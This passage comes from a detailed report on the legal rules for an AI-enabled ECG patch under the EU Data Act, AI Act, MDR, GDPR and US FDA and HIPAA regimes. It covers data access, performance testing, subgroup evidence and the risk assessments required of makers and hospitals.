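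Under Article 6, the recipient may use the data only for the purposes it agreed with the hospital, and must delete them when it no longer needs them. The largest online platforms, which the EU designates as "gatekeepers", cannot receive data through this route, although the hospital or the recipient may still store the data on a gatekeeper's cloud service.

Because the ECGs concern patients rather than the hospital, each of these transfers also needs a legal ground and an exception for health data under the GDPR, and the Data Act provides neither. Obtaining traces to treat the patient is usually easy to justify, but sending them to a university for research needs a separate justification. The maker must check that these requirements are met before it releases personal data, and it can supply anonymised data if there is no legal ground. A maker that does not want to share could use this check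 to delay, so the hospital should state its ground in the request.

### The contract a maker needs to train on device data

Article 4(13) of the Data Act allows a data holder, such as the device maker, to use non-personal product data only under a contract with the user, such as a hospital. The contract must make the purposes clear, which may include developing new products. The maker may not use the data to gain insights into the hospital's finances or operations that could weaken the hospital's commercial position. According to the European Commission, the rule has applied since 12 September 2025, including to older products. A maker that cannot identify the user despite reasonable efforts should be able to continue using the data until the user comes forward.

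For personal data, the maker also needs its own legal ground and exception under the GDPR. According to a recital of the Data Act, a contract does not permit the processing of health data. The battery log may also be personal data if the maker can link it to a patient.

To train on anonymised traces, the maker needs a ground under the GDPR for the anonymisation itself. It also needs the Munich hospital's agreement under Article 4(13) of the Data Act, because the anonymised traces are non-personal product data. The hospital could refuse, limit the use to finding faults, or ask for payment. Article 4(14) bars the maker from passing non-personal product data to another AI company, except to fulfil its contract with the hospital. The Ohio hospital can obtain similar control over de-identified data only through its contract.

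### When the maker can refuse or limit access

The Act does not allow the maker to refuse access just because it calls the data a trade secret. The European Commission explains why: data holders decide for themselves which data to label this way. Suppose the patch's fault messages reveal how it suppresses noise from a patient's movements. The maker must go through up to three stages:

1. It identifies the secret data and agrees on proportionate safeguards with the hospital, such as a confidentiality agreement and access for named engineers only.
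2. If they cannot agree, or the hospital breaks the agreement, the maker may withhold the secret data or suspend sharing.
3. In exceptional circumstances, the maker may refuse access to specific data if it can demonstrate that disclosure is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage despite the safeguards.

Serious economic damage means serious and irreparable loss. The maker must give objective reasons, such as how new and unusual the product is. At the second and third stages, it must explain its decision to the hospital in writing and notify the competent authority. A refusal under the Data Act does not limit the patient's rights under the GDPR.

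The maker and the hospital may also agree to restrict access if that access would threaten security requirements laid down by law and risk serious harm to people's health, safety or security. A live connection that let outsiders send commands to the patch could qualify, but a request for a finished recording almost certainly would not.

Neither the hospital nor a recipient may use the data to develop a connected product that competes with the patch, but the Act does not prohibit using it to develop a competing service. A start-up that met the GDPR's requirements could therefore probably use the hospital's traces to train its own arrhythmia software for the same patch, but it could not use them to design a rival patch. The maker might object that the software is part of its product. A recital partly answers this objection with a test of whether users would regard the two products as interchangeable,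 given their characteristics, price and intended use.

The exemption for small firms can remove the right to the data. The duties to share do not apply to data from products made by companies with fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million, unless the company belongs to a larger group or makes the product as a subcontractor. Companies that have been medium-sized for less than a year are also exempt, as are products from medium-sized companies during their first year on the market. On its wording, the exemption extends to the contract rule in Article 4(13). If the patch's maker were a start-up with 30 employees, the hospital would have to negotiate for its data, even though the patients and the risks would be the same.

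A hospital that disagrees with a refusal can complain to the competent authority, which must decide without undue delay whether sharing has to start or resume. Complaints about personal data go to the data protection authority. The hospital can also go to court or, if the maker agrees, use a certified dispute settlement body. That body must decide within 90 days, and its decision is binding only if both sides accepted this in advance. If the hospital wins, the maker pays the body's fees and the hospital's reasonable expenses. If the hospital loses, it normally does not have to reimburse the maker.

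### Unfair terms and public emergencies

Article 13 protects the hospital against unfair data terms only if the supplier imposed them. A term counts as imposed if the hospital tried to negotiate it and could not influence it, so the hospital should keep a record of its attempts. The supplier then has to prove that it did not impose the term. A clause that excludes liability for gross negligence is always unfair. The Act presumes a clause unfair if it prevents the hospital from obtaining a copy of its data during the contract or for a reasonable period afterwards. Article 13 does not cover the price.

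Public authorities can request data in an emergency if they cannot get the data in time by other means. During an epidemic of a disease that damages the heart, a health authority could ask the maker how often patches had detected irregular rhythms. This part of the Act covers more than raw data, so the request could include rhythm labels. The authority may request personal data only if non-personal data are not enough, and then in pseudonymised form. The maker has five working days to decline the request or ask for changes, and can do so only on limited grounds.

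### Changes proposed in the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus proposal would add a ground for refusing to disclose trade secrets. According to slides published by the Council of the EU, it would cover unlawful acquisition, use or disclosure involving companies in, or controlled by, countries with weaker protection. A device maker could, for example, object to sending fault data to a laboratory whose parent company is in such a country. The maker would still have to substantiate its refusal and notify the authority. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* notes that the proposal would also limit public authorities' requests for data almost entirely to emergencies.

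Member states disagreed about how much further to go. Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Austria and Portugal wanted stronger protection for trade secrets, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. *Regulating Data* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports that a compromise text of 22 June kept the new ground and asked the Commission for guidance on proving serious economic damage. Several governments also wanted to end the automatic duty to notify the authority. Czechia objected, in comments published by the Council of the EU, that the draft would make the exceptions widely applicable and undermine the Act's main principles. Business groups, by contrast, called for removing trade secrets from the Act entirely, in a statement published by the Czech industry confederation SP ČR (2026).

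The digital rights network EDRi (2026) opposes the wider grounds for refusal because they would shift control towards the companies that hold the data. A draft opinion for Parliament's legal affairs committee (European Parliament, 2026) would keep refusal as a last resort after technical, organisational and contractual safeguards. A joint draft report from two other committees would add rules on oversight of the Act, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). None of these changes is law, and negotiations cannot start until Parliament adopts its position.

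Hospitals would lose more from removing the duty to notify authorities of refusals than from the new ground for refusing. National authorities must report certain refusals to the Commission each year, and without notifications they would learn of unjustified refusals only when a customer complained.

### Device makers' objections and the case for access

Device makers opposed much of the Data Act before its adoption. MedTech Europe (2022), their European trade association, argued that EU device law already sets strict requirements for design, safety and security, and that terms such as "data" and "user" needed precise definitions. Citeline's *EU Opening Pandora’s Box With Data Act, Warns Medical Imaging Body COCIR* reports that the medical imaging association COCIR and other industry groups called the proposal a "huge leap into the unknown". HLC's *EU Digital Omnibus and Data Act* describes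 a further concern that recipients could use the data to reverse-engineer products or algorithms.

The objection about overlapping rules is partly valid. If the maker adds an export function to a certified patch, it may have to test the function for security flaws, update its technical documentation and consult its notified body. But access to the data does not exempt anyone from device law, so a company that sells software to diagnose patients from the patch's traces must certify that software as a medical device.

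Reverse engineering is less of a concern for the traces than for fault messages or technical settings, because the traces record a patient's heartbeat, which is not the maker's secret. A competitor could learn to imitate the software by comparing many traces with their labels, but the hospital already receives the labels as a customer, and the maker can restrict their reuse by contract. The Act does not require the maker to hand over the model or the confidence scores, which would be more useful for copying the software.

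The Data Act's recitals justify access mainly on economic grounds. The user helps to generate the data, and the manufacturer's control over it can prevent the user from choosing another service. For medical AI, access also gives the hospital evidence that does not depend on the manufacturer. The Munich hospital could have cardiologists read 500 traces without seeing the software's results, and then count the cases of atrial fibrillation the software missed. The Act bans using the data to study the manufacturer's economic situation, assets or production methods, but it does not ban using the data to test whether the product works.

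## Showing that the product performs as claimed

The maker of the ECG patch, not the Munich hospital, has to show before the first sale that the software detects atrial fibrillation as well as the brochure promises. In the EU, the MDR already requires this evidence, and the AI Act will add duties on testing, data and disclosure from August 2028. In the United States, the FDA reviews the evidence.

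### What accuracy figures mean for patients

Suppose the brochure gives the software a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Sensitivity is the share of people with atrial fibrillation whom the software flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the software correctly leaves alone. The results for a hospital also depend on prevalence, the share of its patients who have the condition. If 50,000 patients wear the patch and 2% of them have atrial fibrillation, the numbers are:

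| | Atrial fibrillation | No atrial fibrillation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 900 | 2,450 | 3,350 |
| No alarm | 100 | 46,550 | 46,650 |
| Total | 1,000 | 49,000 | 50,000 |

Only 27% of the alarms are correct, so cardiologists would review almost three false alarms for every true one. A patient who gets no alarm has a 99.8% chance of being free of atrial fibrillation, but 100 patients with the condition would go undiagnosed.

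The same software can look much better in a different population. In a heart clinic where 10% of patients have atrial fibrillation, 67% of the alarms would be right, even with the same sensitivity and specificity. The choice of metric also matters. The patch gives the correct result 94.9% of the time, but a dummy patch that never raised an alarm would be correct 98% of the time.

### Testing against thresholds set in advance

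Article 9(8) of the AI Act, in the amended text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, requires providers to test a high-risk system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand to suit its intended purpose. They may test at any time during development but must test before the system goes on the market. Under Article 9(6), the tests must ensure that the system performs consistently for its purpose and help the provider choose measures against the risks it has identified.

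Setting the thresholds before testing prevents the maker from choosing whichever figures look best. The patch's software calculates a probability of atrial fibrillation for each recording, and the maker decides how high it must be to trigger an alarm. A lower trigger catches more cases but causes more false alarms. A maker that knew the test results could pick the trigger and metric on which the product performed best for those particular recordings.

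The Act does not define a probabilistic threshold. A reasonable one for the patch would require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be at least 85% for sensitivity and 94% for specificity. A confidence interval is a range of true values compatible with the test results. If the software detected 900 of 1,000 cases, the interval for sensitivity would run from about 88% to 92%, and the patch would meet the sensitivity requirement.

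Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and Article 8 requires providers to take account of the intended purpose and the state of the art, but nothing in the Act requires the maker to choose 85% rather than 60%. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which would standardise how makers measure accuracy but would not set a minimum level.

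A good argument against a single minimum is that a patch for screening healthy people should avoid false alarms, while one for patients who have just had a stroke should miss as few cases as possible. But without a minimum, the maker decides whether the product performs well enough, and the only outside check before sale comes from a notified body that the maker pays. The reference to the state of the art offers some protection, because a maker whose patch missed 40% of cases would struggle to call this appropriate if competing patches missed 10%.

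Article 15 also requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, so the provider should test the patch with a loose electrode and on patients who are exercising. Systems that keep learning during use need protection against feedback loops. If cardiologists reviewed only the recordings that triggered alarms and the software learned from their corrections, it would learn from its false alarms but never from the cases it missed. Providers must also guard against attacks such as data poisoning, in which an attacker adds mislabelled ECGs to the training data. The article also requires consistent performance over the product's lifetime, and checking this depends on monitoring after sale.

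### When data are sufficiently representative

Article 10 sets quality rules for three kinds of data. Providers use training data to fit the model, validation data to tune it, and testing data for an independent evaluation at the end. "Validation" therefore has a narrower meaning in the AI Act than in medicine, where it often means confirming that a product works in patients. For the patch, an independent test requires at least that no patient's recordings appear in both the training and the testing data. Otherwise the software could score well by recognising the heartbeat of a patient from its training data. If a system does not learn from data, Article 10 covers only its testing data.

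Providers must document where the data came from, how they labelled and cleaned them, and what they assumed the data measured. They must also look for biases likely to affect health or lead to discrimination, and identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance. They may use sensitive data for these checks only under the conditions of Article 4a. Labelling needs particular care because the "correct" diagnosis in a test is itself a human judgement. The maker could have two cardiologists read each trace independently and a third decide when they disagree.

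Under Article 10(3), the data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. Their statistical properties must suit the people on whom the system is meant to be used. Providers can meet these requirements with one data set or a combination. Under Article 10(4), the data must also reflect the geographical, behavioural and functional setting of use where the intended purpose requires it. A system trained and tested on data from such a setting is presumed to meet Article 10(4) under Article 42. For the patch, ECGs from German wards would help more than ECGs from an American intensive care unit. The presumption does not extend to Article 10(3), so the maker must still show that the patients in the data are representative.

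A data set can mirror the population exactly and still contain too few cases from a small group. Suppose 2,000 of the 50,000 test patients belong to an ethnic minority, which is their exact share of the population. At a prevalence of 2%, 40 of them have atrial fibrillation. The software detects 36, or 90%, the same as in the whole test. But 40 cases are a small sample. The Wilson method, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, uses the observed share *p*, the number of cases *n* and, for 95% confidence, *z* = 1.96:

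(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 40, the interval runs from about 77% to 96%. The software might work better in this group than in others, or it might miss almost one case in four. A serious bias therefore remains possible, although the result does not show one.

If the maker also applied its 85% threshold to the minority, the patch would fail. It would pass if it detected 180 of 200 cases, but that is five times as many cases as the maker has. At the same prevalence, the maker would have to record 10,000 people from the minority instead of 2,000. It could save effort by taking confirmed cases from hospital archives, but these may be unusually clear and make the software look better than it is.

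The MDCG supports reading "sufficiently representative" in terms of the number of cases. It expects relevant patient characteristics, such as age, sex, ethnicity, location and medical condition, to appear in a sample large enough that results can reasonably be generalised. It gives no minimum for any group.

A practical rule would require enough cases from each group in which there is a medical or technical reason to expect the product to perform differently. For the patch, these groups might include very old patients, people with pacemakers and people whose skin makes good electrode contact difficult. Where cases are lacking, the maker should collect more, exclude the group from the intended purpose or disclose the uncertainty. A strict rule for every possible subgroup would be unworkable, because five age groups, two sexes and four ethnic origins produce 40 combinations. With 200 cases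 each, the maker would need 8,000 people with atrial fibrillation, or a study of 400,000 patients at 2% prevalence.

### The instructions for use and the technical file

Article 13 requires providers to supply deployers with clear and complete instructions for use. For the Munich hospital, the most useful contents are:

- the intended purpose
- the level of accuracy the maker has tested and the hospital can expect, including the metrics
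- foreseeable circumstances that reduce accuracy or create risks
- when appropriate, performance for specific groups of patients
- when appropriate, information about the training, validation and testing data
- changes to the system and its performance that the maker planned in advance

The words "when appropriate" could allow a maker to omit results for subgroups. A maker with only 40 cases from a minority group could argue that the figure for that group is too uncertain to publish, although a hospital with many such patients would have good reason to want it. The Act also does not expressly require makers to report the share of alarms that are correct. A hospital can calculate this share from the sensitivity and specificity, but only if it knows the prevalence of the condition among its own patients and thinks to do so.

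Planned changes to a product also need performance evidence. *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products under AI Act* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that manufacturers must specify these changes clearly at the time of the conformity assessment. The documentation should describe the product's expected initial performance and how the manufacturer will validate later changes. If the manufacturer plans to retrain the patch's software every year, it could commit to testing each version on the same locked set of recordings and releasing it only if sensitivity has not fallen.

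Notified bodies and authorities see much more than hospitals do. Article 11 of the AI Act requires the maker to draw up technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date. For a medical device, one file serves both the AI Act and the MDR, covering the design, data, main development choices and test results. Smaller companies may use a simplified form for the AI Act's part, and notified bodies must accept it. The AI Act does not entitle the hospital to a copy of the file.

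### Clinical evaluation and the notified body

Testing the software against cardiologists' labels shows whether it recognises atrial fibrillation, but not whether patients are better off. The MDR addresses patient benefit through clinical evaluation, a planned and ongoing assessment of clinical data on the device. According to the MDCG, the evidence should support the device's clinical benefit in the intended patient population. The AI Act does not state this requirement in these terms.

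The MDCG's guidance on clinical evidence for software divides the task into three parts. The patch's maker would first show that the output relates to a real medical condition, which is easy because doctors have long linked atrial fibrillation to stroke. It would then show that the software processes the signal correctly and reliably. Finally, it would show that the results are accurate and useful when the intended users apply the patch to the intended patients.

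Better detection does not automatically improve health. Svendsen and colleagues (2021), in *Implantable loop recorder detection of atrial fibrillation to prevent stroke*, randomly assigned about 6,000 older Danes at raised risk of stroke to receive an implanted heart monitor or usual care. Doctors found atrial fibrillation in 32% of the monitored group and 12% of the usual-care group, and treated many more of the monitored group with anticoagulants. Strokes or related arterial blockages occurred in 4.5% of the monitored group and 5.6% of the usual-care group, a difference that could have arisen by chance. The MDR does not require the patch's maker to prove that the patch prevents strokes, because the regulation's definition of clinical benefit includes outcomes related to diagnosis. If the brochure claimed that the patch prevents strokes, the maker would need separate evidence for that claim.

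The manufacturer specifies and justifies how much clinical evidence it needs. Most class III and implantable devices require a clinical investigation, which is a study of the device in people. For a class IIb patch, the manufacturer may be able to rely on published studies, archived recordings or data from an equivalent device. If it runs an investigation, the MDCG counts this as real-world testing under the AI Act and leaves the conditions for the testing to device law.

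The notified body then checks the manufacturer's conclusions. Under MDCG guidance (2020), it must document whether a claimed equivalent device is similar enough and whether the data are relevant and adequate. For features the manufacturer presents as innovative, it assesses how far specific data support each claim. Suppose the manufacturer justified its patch with studies of an older model that used different electrodes and a different algorithm. The notified body would have to ask why those results should apply to the new model.

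From August 2028, notified bodies will gain stronger powers to examine the AI itself, because Article 43(3) of the AI Act extends parts of Annex VII to medical devices. A notified body can have access to the training, validation and testing data where this is relevant and necessary for its work. If the maker's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. As a last resort, it can request access to the trained model. A notified body could therefore run the patch's software on its own ECGs instead of relying on the maker's report. However, notified bodies review many class IIa and IIb files only by sampling, so some products may reach the market without such a test.

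### Standards that are still missing

Harmonised standards, the technical standards that European organisations write at the Commission's request, could define words such as "appropriate" and "representative" more precisely. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a system that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Providers may use other methods, but they then have to demonstrate compliance without that presumption.

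In May 2023, the Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to develop standards for high-risk AI. The European Parliament's research service reports that the two organisations missed the first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. By 21 October 2026, the only harmonised standard available was one on quality management systems.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as the first standard in support of the AI Act and notes that it is not specific to any sector. It became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The Estonian standards body EVS says the standard mainly supports Article 17, so it concerns how a company organises its work. A maker could follow it fully and still have software that misses too many arrhythmias. Its formal effect is also uncertain, because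 Article 40 ties the presumption of conformity for high-risk systems to Section 2 of the chapter, which contains the performance requirements, while Article 17 is in Section 3.

The standards that matter more for performance are still drafts. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, lists projects on data sets, bias, transparency, cybersecurity and the accuracy of computer vision. None of the major European drafts on the list deals specifically with software that reads signals such as ECGs. The closest match is an international draft on measuring the performance of classification systems. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the draft on risk management went to national members for comment in May 2026.

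To save time, CEN and CENELEC may publish a standard without the usual formal vote if the consultation is positive, under their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They will then deal with the comments in the next version. This helps makers prepare for 2028, but companies could be relying on a standard while a technical objection to how it measures bias remains unresolved. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) raises a related concern about how openly the standards are developed.

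If standards are not ready in time, Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt common specifications, which create the same presumption. A provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. Without either, the maker can still use existing medical standards, such as the American ANSI/AAMI EC57, which sets out how to test and report the performance of software that analyses heart rhythms. Makers often run these tests on public databases. One of the best known, the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, contains half-hour recordings from only 47 people. Testing on it makes results comparable, but a good score hardly shows that a patch worn for two weeks works for every group of patients.

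### Why the GDPR and HIPAA set no performance test

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. This protects people against wrong information about them, such as an ECG filed under another patient's name, but it sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity. In Nowak (C-434/16), the EU Court of Justice held that accuracy depends on the purpose for which the data were collected. Wrong answers in a candidate's exam paper were therefore not inaccurate data, because the paper was meant to record what the candidate knew.

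The ruling does not fit a diagnostic label perfectly. An entry stating that a healthy patient has atrial fibrillation is inaccurate, but a record that "the software reported atrial fibrillation" is accurate. The patient can ask the hospital to correct the inaccurate entry, but correcting 2,450 such entries would not change the software.

HIPAA's Security Rule protects the integrity of electronic health information, which means guarding it against improper alteration or destruction. A false alarm that reaches the Ohio hospital's records unchanged does not breach this requirement. HIPAA also lets patients request amendments to their records, but neither provision requires anyone to test the product before sale.

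### What American regulators require

The FDA clears nearly all AI-enabled devices through the 510(k) procedure, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The patch's maker would compare its product with an existing ECG monitor that detects atrial fibrillation, and tests on archived recordings might be enough. This is quicker than a new trial, but if the evidence for the older monitor was weak, the evidence for the new one can be weak too.

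For a type of device without a predicate, a company can make a De Novo request, and the FDA may then set special requirements for that type. ECG software sold directly to consumers followed this route. The regulation for this software requires clinical testing that reports sensitivity and either specificity or the share of alarms that are correct, but it sets no minimum values. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the company must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

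In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that resembles the AI Act's approach. It recommends test data independent of the training data, results for relevant subgroups with confidence intervals, and clear information for users. It includes a sample "model card" for presenting that information. FDA guidance, draft or final, does not bind companies, but a maker that ignores it can expect questions during the review.

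Since 2016, federal law has excluded some software that supports a doctor's decisions from FDA review, provided the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The exclusion does not cover software that analyses signals such as ECGs, so the patch does not qualify. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on decision support and relaxed its approach to some programs that give doctors a single recommendation.

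Federal certification of health record software partly fills this gap. Under the HTI-1 rule, developers of certified record systems have had to disclose 31 "source attributes" since 1 January 2025 for each predictive tool that they supply as part of the system. The attributes include the tool's purpose, the data behind it, its performance in tests, any external validation and the steps taken to make it fair. The rule sets no minimum standard that a tool must meet. Certification is voluntary, although hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts in some Medicare payments. The rule covers the patch's software only if the developer of a certified record system supplies it as part of that system.

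In December 2025, the office that runs the certification program proposed removing these model card requirements as part of a wider effort to cut its rules. A hospital that wants the information for as long as it uses a tool should therefore require it by contract.

### How much evidence makers publish

The best-known example of a hospital's results differing from a developer's figures is a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record systems, developed the model, and hundreds of US hospitals used it before *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) was published. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, of which 2,552 involved sepsis.

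The researchers measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63 in Michigan. At the alert threshold they used, the model flagged 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. The study covered one health system and an early version of the model, which Epic later revised, so it is weak evidence about the current product. It does show how long a widely used tool could go without independent testing.

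In Europe, *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2021) examined 100 CE-marked AI products for radiology. Antonissen and colleagues (2025) repeated the review three years later with 173 products.

| | Review of 2020 | Review of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 100 | 173 |
| Vendors | 54 | 90 |
| Products with peer-reviewed evidence | 36% | 66% |
| Products with evidence beyond technical or diagnostic accuracy | 18% | 31% |
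| Studies independent of the vendor | 49% | 45% |
| Prospective studies | 19% | 16% |

The number of products without any published evidence fell only from 64 to 59, so most of the improvement came from growth in the market. The quality of the studies changed less than their number. The share of prospective studies did not rise. In these studies, researchers plan the test before they collect the data, which makes it harder to select favourable cases.

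Hospitals also learn little from makers' public documents. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) scored 14 CE-marked radiology products on how much their makers disclosed about topics such as training data, ethical considerations and limits on use. The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. The sample is small, but these makers had volunteered to be assessed or had published enough to make it possible, so other products may not score higher.

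American summaries have similar gaps, even though the FDA publishes one for each cleared device. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 903 devices. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them, or 56%. Of these, 41 had a prospective study and 12 a randomised one. Only 29% gave results or data by sex, and 23% addressed age groups. An earlier review of 692 devices (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) found that 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests. With so little detail, a hospital cannot do even the simple subgroup calculation for the 40 minority patients.

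A lack of published studies does not prove that a product lacks evidence. A notified body or the FDA may have seen confidential studies, and products that rely on established methods may need fewer new ones. But most of this evidence stays out of public view under the MDR, which requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implantable and class III devices. The maker of the class IIb patch therefore does not have to publish one. Until the AI Act's disclosure duties begin in 2028, the Munich hospital's best option is to require the clinical evaluation report, including the number of cases in each subgroup, as a condition of purchase.

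## Carrying out the required risk assessments

Performance tests measure how often the ECG patch gives a wrong result. The maker and the hospitals must also work out whom a wrong result could hurt, how badly, and what they can do about it. They must consider risks unrelated to accuracy too, such as the theft of recordings. EU and US law divide this work among four assessments.

| Assessment | Who does it | When | Risks that count | Who sees the result |
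|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (MDR and ISO 14971; AI Act, Article 9) | Maker | Before sale and for the product's whole life; the AI Act's part from August 2028 | Harm to health and safety; under the AI Act, also to fundamental rights | Notified body; authorities on request |
| Data protection impact assessment (GDPR, Article 35) | Controller: the maker for training, the Munich hospital for use | Before the processing starts, and again if the risk changes | Harm to people's rights and freedoms from the use of their data | Data protection authority, on request or if a high risk remains |
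| Fundamental rights impact assessment (AI Act, Article 27) | Public hospitals and some other deployers, for listed uses only | Before first use, from December 2027 | Harm to the people and groups that the system affects | Market surveillance authority |
| Security risk analysis (HIPAA, 45 CFR 164.308) | Ohio hospital; maker as its business associate | Continuously, with no fixed interval | Loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of electronic patient data | Office for Civil Rights, on request |

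The patch needs all of these except the fundamental rights impact assessment, because detecting arrhythmias is not a listed use.

### The maker's risk management

The MDR already requires manufacturers to run a risk management system. Most follow ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risks. Zanon Diaz (2025) counts its European version among the most relevant harmonised standards for manufacturers under the MDR. The standard defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and Article 3 of the AI Act uses the same definition. The maker of the patch would go through these steps:

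1. Identify hazards, such as a loose electrode that hides irregular beats.
2. Estimate how likely each hazard is to cause harm, and how serious the harm would be.
3. Compare the estimates with limits that the maker set in advance.
4. Reduce the risks, first through safer design, then through protective measures such as a loose-electrode alarm, and finally through warnings and training.
5. Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable in view of the benefits.
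6. Collect information after sale and update the estimates.

At the accuracy stated in the brochure, the software misses atrial fibrillation in 100 of 50,000 patients, or 0.2%. If 3% of people with untreated atrial fibrillation have a stroke within a year, each patient's yearly risk of having a missed case and then a stroke is 0.2% × 3% = 0.006%, or three strokes among the 50,000. The patch does not cause all three, since many of the patients with missed cases would have gone undiagnosed without it. The maker needs to estimate how many would have had another test if a report showing no atrial fibrillation had not reassured their doctor.

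The maker could lower the alarm threshold. If this raised sensitivity from 90% to 95% and reduced specificity from 95% to 90%, missed cases would fall from 100 to 50, but false alarms would double from 2,450 to 4,900. Some patients with false alarms might bleed from anticoagulants they do not need. The MDR requires the maker to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefits and risks, so the maker has to weigh the harm from missed cases against the harm from false alarms.

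Article 9 of the AI Act, in the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, sets out a similar cycle. The provider identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks, evaluates them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, adds what it learns after sale, and takes measures in nearly the same order. The main addition is risks to fundamental rights, including privacy and freedom from discrimination. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to adversely affect people under 18 and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups. Like the MDR, Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, but it doesn't mention benefits, so it is unclear how far the cases the patch finds can justify the ones it misses.

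Article 9(3) limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The duty therefore covers a confusing alarm screen but not a shortage of cardiologists at the Munich hospital, even though the shortage could delay treatment just as much.

The European standard on AI risk management is still a draft. CEN/CENELEC's *prCEN ISO/TS 24971-2*, a separate project approved in 2024, is meant to explain how to apply ISO 14971 to machine learning without changing its process.

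### The data protection impact assessment

Under Article 35 of the GDPR, a controller must carry out an impact assessment before it starts processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The article gives large-scale use of health data as an example. Germany's data protection authorities also list health data that sensors collect repeatedly and send to a central body, a description that fits the patch well. A single doctor's ordinary patient files do not normally count as large-scale processing.

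The maker and the Munich hospital each need an assessment because they control different operations. The maker's assessment covers training, so it must consider the people whose archived ECGs trained the software, even if they never wear a patch. The hospital's assessment covers the patients who wear the patch. The maker must help with the hospital's assessment because it is the hospital's processor. From August 2028, Article 26(9) of the AI Act will also require the hospital to use the maker's instructions for use when preparing its assessment.

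Each data protection impact assessment under the GDPR must describe the processing and its purposes, examine whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out measures to address those risks. The other three assessments have no real equivalent to the examination of necessity. The Munich hospital might find that the maker plans to store full traces for five years, although the hospital needs them only until a cardiologist has confirmed the report. Deleting the traces earlier would reduce the damage from a leak more reliably than adding another firewall.

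The risks to assess under the GDPR include physical harm and discrimination as well as loss of privacy, so the hospital can consider wrong diagnoses in its assessment. But the GDPR prescribes no clinical method for estimating these risks, and a privacy team may have little to add to the maker's figures.

The controller must consult its data protection officer, if it has one, and, where appropriate, seek the views of the people affected or their representatives. It does not have to publish the assessment. If a high risk would remain despite the planned measures, the controller must consult the data protection authority before starting. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice and can take six more in complex cases.

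The national lists of processing that needs an assessment still apply, but the Digital Omnibus proposal would replace them with a single EU list and add a common template.

### When a hospital must assess fundamental rights

Article 27 of the AI Act applies only to systems that are high-risk under Article 6(2), which covers the uses listed in Annex III. The duty falls on public bodies and on private organisations that provide public services, including many private hospitals. It also falls on every deployer of systems for two financial uses, one of which is pricing life and health insurance.

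Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a public hospital to assess software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, because Annex III lists emergency triage. It does not require an assessment for a device that looks for cancer in mammograms, which is high-risk only through product law, even though a missed cancer can be as deadly as a triage error. One reason for the distinction is that a notified body checks the cancer detector's safety, while many of the uses listed in Annex III involve decisions about access to services. But the notified body does not examine how the detector will affect a particular hospital's patients.

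Suppose the Munich hospital buys triage software in 2028. Article 27(1) requires six elements, which the hospital could fill in as follows:

| Required element | Entry for the triage software |
|---|---|
| Process in which the hospital uses the system | A nurse enters symptoms; the software suggests one of five urgency levels |
| Period and frequency of use | Day and night, for every walk-in patient |
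| People and groups affected | All emergency patients, including those who speak little German |
| Specific risks of harm | Someone who describes a heart attack in unusual words waits too long |
| Human oversight | The nurse can change the level at any time |
| Measures if harm occurs | Return to manual triage; a named contact for complaints |

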